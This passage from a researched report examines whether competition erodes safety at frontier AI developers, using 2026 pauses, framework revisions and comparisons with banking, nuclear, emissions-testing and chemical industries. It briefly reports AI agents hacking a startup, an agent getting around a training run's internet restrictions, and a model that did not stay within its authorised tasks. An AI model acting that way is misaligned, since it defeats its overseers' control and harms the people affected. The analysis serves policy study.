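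Supporters also say that pacing would hurt the leaders and help everyone else. A thread defending Anthropic, archived by the newsletter The Code, argues that the company wants to restrain only the very best models and leave developers that are catching up alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the leader gives up its lead. A cartel would normally try to hold back newcomers instead. But this argument works only until the newcomers catch up. Their models would then be equally dangerous, so the limit would have to bind them too to keep anyone safe. Nobody could then overtake the leaders by building a more capable model, and the leaders would keep their brands and customers.

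Erickson also objected that Amodei's September essay omitted product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei answers this in his second essay, where he writes that complying with new AI laws shouldn't protect companies from liability (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### What outsiders would need to check

A developer that slows down needs proof that its rivals have done so too. A company can stop releasing models and keep improving them internally, so release dates don't prove a slowdown. An inspector would need to know when each large training run started, how capable the unreleased models are, and whether the company is using them to build their successors.

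Outsiders can currently verify very little of this. Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Diario TI reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures either, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

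To rule out a cartel, critics would need an inspector independent of the companies to find that the limit responds to a measured danger and ends when safeguards improve, that the companies still compete on price, and that a newcomer can meet the same standard. Sacks claims that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei's answer is to let evaluators publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Infobae notes that the company could still remove sensitive information. According to thezvi, evaluators haven't yet received the full employee-like access that developers promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

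Better information about rivals also makes a cartel easier to run, since its members need to catch anyone who cheats. An evaluator who told every developer about the others' training plans would help them slow down together, but could also help them avoid competing. Publishing only whether each company has stayed within the limit would reveal less, but it would also give rivals less warning that one of them was about to exceed it.

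## How have AI developers treated safety under competitive pressure?

Since 2025 the leading AI developers have weakened some of their safety promises, but they have also paused training and held back models. Theoretical models of an AI race predict the weakened promises. The pauses and held-back models are harder to interpret, because companies had several reasons to be careful in 2026. Developers sometimes cite competition as the reason for a change, but more often critics infer that it was.

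### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. The revised framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

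The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when people can get around them by switching models. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's filters would stop 90 of them. If a rival sells an equally capable model without filters, those 90 can use that one instead. The argument is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own, because a rival's runaway agent doesn't make OpenAI's any less dangerous, but the clause doesn't distinguish between the two dangers.

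If every developer adopted such a clause, each could use it to lower its safeguards to just above the least careful company's level, but not below that level. The more rivals a developer has, the lower that level is likely to be. For example, if each company's safeguards were equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, the least careful rival would score 50 on average for a developer with one rival and 20 for a developer with four.

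OpenAI's safety advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a release is safe enough, so rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI announcing it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause itself.

The revision made several other changes:

| Change in April 2025 | Effect | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements can fall if a rival releases a dangerous model | Looser | The rival may already have raised the risk |
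| Persuasion is no longer covered | Looser | It doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological dangers move to a research list | Looser | Building such weapons takes classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get |
| AI self-improvement gets its own category, while other kinds of autonomy move to the research list | Mixed | Self-improvement is a distinct danger, and the others need more study |

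OpenAI cited rivals' conduct as a reason only for the first change, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both that change and the decision to make persuasion tests optional. Fewer mandatory tests help a company release models sooner, so competition may have influenced the persuasion decision too, but OpenAI didn't say so.

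Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards against catastrophe. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

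A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts numbers on the argument against stopping alone. It considers a case where AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has, for example, a one-in-four chance of building it first, dropping out would lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 65 to 60 percent.

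But that assumes Anthropic doesn't make other developers speed up. If its presence accelerates the race enough to lower everybody's chances by more than five percentage points, the world would be better off without it. thezvi argues that Anthropic does push others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the company's example has reduced overall risk.

### Shorter tests and late reports

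The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the company revised its framework shortly after these reports.

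Testing time fell as rivals caught up with GPT-4. This fits the race models, but the evidence covers only one company at two points in time. Some later releases were also small updates, which may need less testing than a new model.

Some developers published their safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Google described its early release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Neither blamed competition, although critics saw it as the cause. When a report is late, customers start using a model before they can read about its dangers, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped tests.

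OpenAI also missed its own target for updating its safety framework. It had expected to revise the 2025 version before any of its models reached "Critical", the framework's level for the most dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might already have reached that level in hacking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Competition isn't necessarily the cause, since models may have improved faster than OpenAI expected.

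Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has cut its safety staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic held back in the second half of 2026. Free Press Journal and NDTV Profit reported OpenAI's pauses, and the Wall Street Journal reported on GPT-6.1 Astra. The other entries come from Amodei's November essay, as described in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

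| Company and month of the decision or announcement | What it held back | Reason it gave or reportedly had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Astra's possible hacking ability and a general tightening of standards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
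| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough |
| Anthropic, November | Full internal use of one frontier model | It needed more testing, monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |
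| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | It wanted to slow AI's improvement of its own successors |

OpenAI said its August measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it announced them only a month after the break-in. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a research and safety executive at OpenAI, said training would stay on hold for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. The September pause also followed an incident in which an agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run.

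A pause after an incident is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a developer that cares about strangers and one that cares only about lawsuits, regulators or its reputation would both stop to fix the problem. If the first kind would pause 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, seeing a pause should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the company cares about strangers from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

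OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites this as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals. This account fits the race models well. But a company that wants rules to bind its competitors also has an interest in stressing how much it loses by acting alone. An estimate of the lost revenue, or of how many months the pause delayed its models, would make the claim easier to judge.

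The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to interpret. A model that does things its users haven't authorised can hurt customers as well as outsiders, so a careful seller would also hold it back to protect sales. Delaying a model that customers would have been happy to use would therefore show more about how OpenAI treats catastrophic risk.

Companies also publicise restraint more readily than shortcuts. A developer can tell customers, employees and legislators that it delayed a model for safety, but may never mention that it dropped a test. Counting only what companies announce therefore makes the industry look more careful than it is.

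### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's pause on releases was separate, though some press reports describe the pretraining delay as a delay to a release. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable.

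Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a complete six-week halt would lose about as much progress as a halt of nearly 12 weeks without that help. Anthropic lost less because it delayed only pretraining.

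The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the industry. If a developer needs 120 days to build each model, waiting 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 12 percent. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, though Anthropic did not give that reason. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

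In effect, Amodei wants every developer to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic is currently willing to wait alone. The race models would predict this difference, since a common rule doesn't put one company behind the others. The difference is only a rough measure of how much competition reduces restraint, because Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and gives up nothing yet by recommending a longer one.

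Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Many of those already moved came from the teams that train and run its models. Moving staff is better evidence of commitment than a changed date, because Anthropic gives up the work those staff would have done on its products.

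Much of the security work also protects Anthropic itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. A thief could use a stolen model against outsiders, but could also sell it in competition with Anthropic, so even a company that cared only about profit would pay for some of this protection. Such a company would have less reason to pay for the alignment work, except where that makes products more reliable.

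### Other possible reasons for the delay

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the release of its next AI model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares opened about 7 percent higher that day, a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company valued at around $1.3 trillion. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, which weakens the idea that they always punish caution.

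However, the increase doesn't prove that investors rewarded safety. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, and technology shares had been volatile. Rumours also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of a powerful new model. Postponing pretraining may also postpone some of its cost. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, so some investors would have known about it before the essay.

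Critics and legislators were also putting pressure on Anthropic. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Democrats had just won control of the House of Representatives, and their House leader had said regulating AI would be a priority. Announcing a delay might help Anthropic persuade the new Congress to adopt its proposals.

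The delay may have hurt Anthropic less because its rival OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. The comment with the 80 and 60 percent figures suggests that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace if each responds to the other, so Anthropic's delay could be an early example. But the two companies stopped different kinds of work at different times, and Amodei presents his decision as Anthropic's own.

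The six-week delay might also have set Anthropic back very little. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. An evaluator inside the company could check this by comparing Anthropic's earlier plans for the chips with how it used them during the delay. If the chips went straight to making existing models more capable, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

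### Competing for employees

Amodei argues that companies also compete on safety when they recruit. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for employees could push AI developers to reduce risks that customers ignore. A bank that buys AI services has little commercial reason to pay for protection against a pandemic, but an engineer may refuse to work for a company that neglects it. Suppose a developer has to pay 50 researchers an extra $200,000 a year each because they would rather work for a more careful rival. Adopting the rival's practices could save it up to $10 million a year, so it would gain from a testing programme that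 cost $5 million, even if no customer noticed.

This works only if researchers can see how companies behave, have other offers and care enough to use them. Researchers may also exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. thezvi suggests that a candidate might praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want. Companies can also respond to recruits' concerns with practices that look better than they are.

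Anthropic competes for staff, but according to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months. Some did so because they think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. One former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters. Their criticism might put pressure on Anthropic to change by making recruitment harder. But if the most worried researchers leave the industry, those who remain may push less for safety.

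At least one safety commitment has spread from Anthropic to a competitor. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, OpenAI made the same promise, though it may also have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in and government pressure. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI has not yet matched that access. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

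### Comparing companies

Indices offer a broader comparison, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful systems, using public information and companies' survey answers.

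| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |

The grades improved while competition was fierce, which is evidence against a steady decline in safety. But no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe in either 2025 edition. The experts and questions also changed somewhat between editions, so a small improvement may not mean much.

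The three highest-scoring companies were also among the strongest developers. This may be because large companies can afford more safety staff and have more valuable reputations to protect, or because companies that are behind cut corners to catch up, as in some of the race models. The index covers too few companies to separate these explanations.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the group of companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies disclosed less. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

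IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model. Its score could mean that business customers reward openness, or that a company outside the race has fewer secrets to keep. The index doesn't measure whether IBM's products are safer, and a company could get credit for transparency by disclosing in detail that it does very little testing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used only public evidence to score 16 companies on how well they kept eight commitments made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they never described, and publishing too much about it could help attackers, but customers and the public still can't tell those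 companies from careless ones.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the frameworks' thresholds. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. But each company sets and can revise its own thresholds, so publishing a framework fulfils only the easier promise. Anthropic's decision to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors also fits poorly with the second promise, which made no exception for companies with close rivals.

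Some of this disclosure is no longer voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets requirements in California and the European Union, and leaves practices that go beyond the law to its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for California's law, according to thezvi. Improvements in disclosure since these laws took effect may therefore be due more to regulators than to customers or rivals. A developer with two documents can also weaken its voluntary promises without breaking the law, as long as it follows the one it wrote for the regulator.

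## What have competition and self-regulation done for safety in other industries?

The record of frontier AI developers covers only a few years, in which models, laws and competitors all changed at the same time. Older industries allow clearer comparisons, because competition sometimes increased for some firms and not for others. Competition seems to have helped safety, or at least not harmed it, where a failure cost the firm itself money, as at nuclear plants. It did damage where customers wanted leniency that harmed other people, as in car emissions tests.

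### Banks with less to lose

Banks share Shavell's judgment-proof problem with AI developers. Deposit insurance makes it worse, because insured depositors have little reason to check how a bank lends their money.

Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks had long been careful because the law protected them from competition. That protection made a bank's licence valuable, and a bank that failed lost it. As competition increased, licences lost value and banks took more risks. Keeley found that large American bank holding companies with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

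Suppose a gamble would add $6 million to a bank's expected profit this year but carries a 10 percent chance of failure. If the bank's future business is worth $100 million, the gamble's expected cost is $10 million, so the owners decline it. If new competitors reduce that value to $40 million, the expected cost falls to $4 million, and the owners accept. This applies Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation to a bank's licence.

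A regulator can make a bank's owners put more of their own money into it, so that they lose more if it fails. In a theoretical paper, *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz argue that because capital is expensive, this requirement also reduces the future profits that give owners a reason to be careful. They recommend combining it with a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors, which would limit price competition.

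John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló showed in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that competition can also make banks safer, because borrowers choose risks too. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can invest it in a safe project that returns $130, or a risky one that has a 70 percent chance of returning $140 and otherwise returns nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner with $25 and the risky one with $24.50 on average, so the owner chooses the safe one. A bank with few rivals might charge 15 percent. The safe project then leaves $15 and the risky one $17.50 on average, because the owner repays nothing if it fails. The owner now chooses the risky project, so the bank's higher rate has made its loan more likely to default.

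Something similar could happen in AI if a business that pays more for access to a model has less left to spend on checking its work. But Keeley's mechanism seems closer to frontier developers' decisions about training and release, since the developers take those risks themselves.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. For example, if yearly incidents fell by three at the sold reactors and by one at the others, the estimated effect of the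 sale would be two fewer incidents a year.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She explains that managers in a competitive wholesale market have an incentive to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $1.2 million a day, so an incident that closes it for a month costs $36 million in revenue.

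The reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate the changes with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. But the industry was consolidating at the same time, and three companies came to control a third of American nuclear capacity. The improvement may be due as much to experienced owners running many reactors as to competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also continued to inspect every plant, so the results provide little evidence of what competition would do without a strict regulator.

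A study of this kind also cannot detect a change in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and that competition doubles that chance. The probability of ten years without an accident falls only from about 90 percent to 82 percent, so ten years without one would be little evidence that the risk had not doubled. Hausman (2014) points out that the reactors are ageing and some may have trouble staying profitable. By Keeley's logic, the owner of a plant that will soon close has less reason to protect it.

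### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars for the state's emissions programme. The state fixes the price (then about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere), so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, stations passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The estimate rose to 0.09 points after the researchers accounted for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

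Pass rates could be higher in crowded areas for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked for patterns that only cheating for customers would explain:

- Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- The rules made it easier to hide faults in cars built before 2001. An extra rival raised the pass rate of those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
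- New stations, which still had to find customers, responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.
- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

The test fee alone gave little reason to cheat, but drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year. One popular car needed about $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year. At the usual margin of about 50 percent, keeping its driver as a customer was worth $1,100 a year, 100 times the lower test fee.

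In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet competition still made stations more lenient. Stricter standards don't necessarily help either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, though owners could hardly have repaired that many cars so quickly.

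The market gave drivers what they wanted but harmed people who breathe the exhaust. AI developers face the same temptation when customers want a model that refuses less. Many of those customers have legitimate reasons, but loosening filters to win them may also help people who intend to harm others.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want an accurate one. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

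*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded to more competition. Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose enough to move about one firm in five up a notch, for example from A− to A. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect was about one firm in nine and statistically weaker.

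The ratings also became less informative. In one test, where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. They acknowledge that rating agencies are unusual. Other research has found that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their work, and their forecasts prove right or wrong within months, while a bond may take 20 years to mature.

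Other economists dispute the result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) added controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' debt between 2000 and 2016, found that the established agencies gave higher ratings after competition from Fitch increased, but lower ones after competition from DBRS, a smaller agency, increased. Pressure from regulators reduced the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence that competition corrupts inspectors is therefore stronger for garages than for rating agencies.

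### Paying auditors from a common pool

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected firm no longer chooses and pays its inspector. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost to take.

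Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes came as a package:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
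3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do this, which cut the figure to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

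Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

Since every plant in the new system got all four changes, the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does show that private inspectors can protect outsiders if the firms they inspect have no power over their pay. But the plants would have had little reason to clean up without a regulator willing to act on the reports.

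### The chemical industry's own rules

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash, who studied environmental codes, finds that trade associations adopt them when the public thinks an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe. The American chemical association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

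The programme had more than 100 recommended practices but few penalties for companies that didn't follow them. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. A member of its board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

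King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each facility's size, what it made and how toxic its emissions were. Companies that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, and there was no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

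A weakness of this comparison is that companies that joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution might have done even worse outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For instance, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at its factory in Louisiana.

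With this correction, membership still didn't reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size, was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been if they hadn't joined. The average plant was reducing this pollution by 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled out more than a year of reductions.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) attributes the difficulty of self-regulation to the harm companies share. A scandal at one company hurts the whole industry, so every company wants the others to behave, but each can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work itself. A weak code may even help bad companies by making them look like good ones, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

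In fairness to the industry, the programme later changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. The two studies don't cover the revised programme. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

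### Why nuclear operators police each other

In 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that run America's nuclear plants also set up a body to regulate themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, grade each plant. The companies' chief executives learn the grades at private meetings, where those whose plants are badly run have to face the others.

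The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Insurance strengthens their common interest in preventing accidents. The operators own a mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for an accident at any other plant if the damages exceed that plant's own insurance.

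INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after inspecting the plant itself. INPO can therefore threaten a stubborn member with something worse than embarrassment, which the chemical association could not do.

Nobody can measure INPO's effect as precisely as Responsible Care's. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no similar outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also toughened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. INPO's reputation as a success rests on detailed accounts of how it works and on the industry's later record, both of which are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

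### How AI compares

The table sets the two attempts at industry self-regulation beside frontier AI.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2002 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Operators must report incidents to the NRC | Public records show yearly emissions | Developers disclose some incidents and may keep others private |
| Long-lived assets | Reactors last for decades and have one use | Plants last for decades | Developers replace models within months and can rent out spare chips |
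| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Partial, since some developers advertise being safer than others |
| Independent inspection | Teams from a body that all operators fund | Companies assessed themselves | Outside evaluators depend on developers for access |
| Credible regulator | The NRC licenses reactors and can close them | The government enforced pollution law but not the code | No American agency licenses frontier models |

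A shared reputation isn't enough, because the chemical industry had one too. The two older industries differ most in inspection and enforcement, and the AI industry is closer to the chemical industry on both.

Assets are harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have very high valuations based on expected future profits, so they have a lot to lose, like Keeley's protected banks. But unlike the owner of a ruined reactor, a developer can recover from a bad model by releasing a better one. Short-lived models also have an advantage, because withdrawing a dangerous one costs less than closing a power station.

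Some failures are easier to notice than others. When a reactor shuts down, the grid immediately loses its power. An AI agent can escape from a test without anyone outside the company noticing, and California alleges that OpenAI didn't disclose most such incidents. A developer could also go years without noticing that a model can help make a pathogen, much as a rating agency can overrate a bond long before it defaults.

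AI developers could copy the nuclear operators' shared insurance. If a law made five developers each liable for up to $10 billion after a serious accident at any one of them, victims could claim up to $50 billion in total, and each developer would have a financial reason to insist on inspecting the others. The pool would still be far too small to cover a catastrophe, and inspectors might pass a rival's trade secrets to their own company.

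The greatest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers is how they compete. When the nuclear operators founded INPO, most were local monopolies with regulated prices. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Florida to run its reactor safely, and it could usually pass the cost of better training on to its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and may believe that the first to reach a capability will win most of the reward. INPO kept working after electricity markets opened to competition, which is encouraging, but by then its inspections were well established, and reactor owners still weren't racing to build the most powerful reactor.

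Nuclear inspectors also know much more than AI evaluators about what to check. They can judge a valve or a control-room drill against decades of experience with similar reactors. Developers and evaluators are still working out what to test in the most capable AI models, so even an honest, independent inspector backed by a strong regulator could approve a dangerous model.

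## How much do AI companies shape the rules that govern them?

The inspections that worked in Gujarat and at American nuclear plants were backed by government regulators that the firms didn't control. AI companies now spend heavily to influence the officials who would regulate them. This spending alone isn't regulatory capture, because it may not change the rules.

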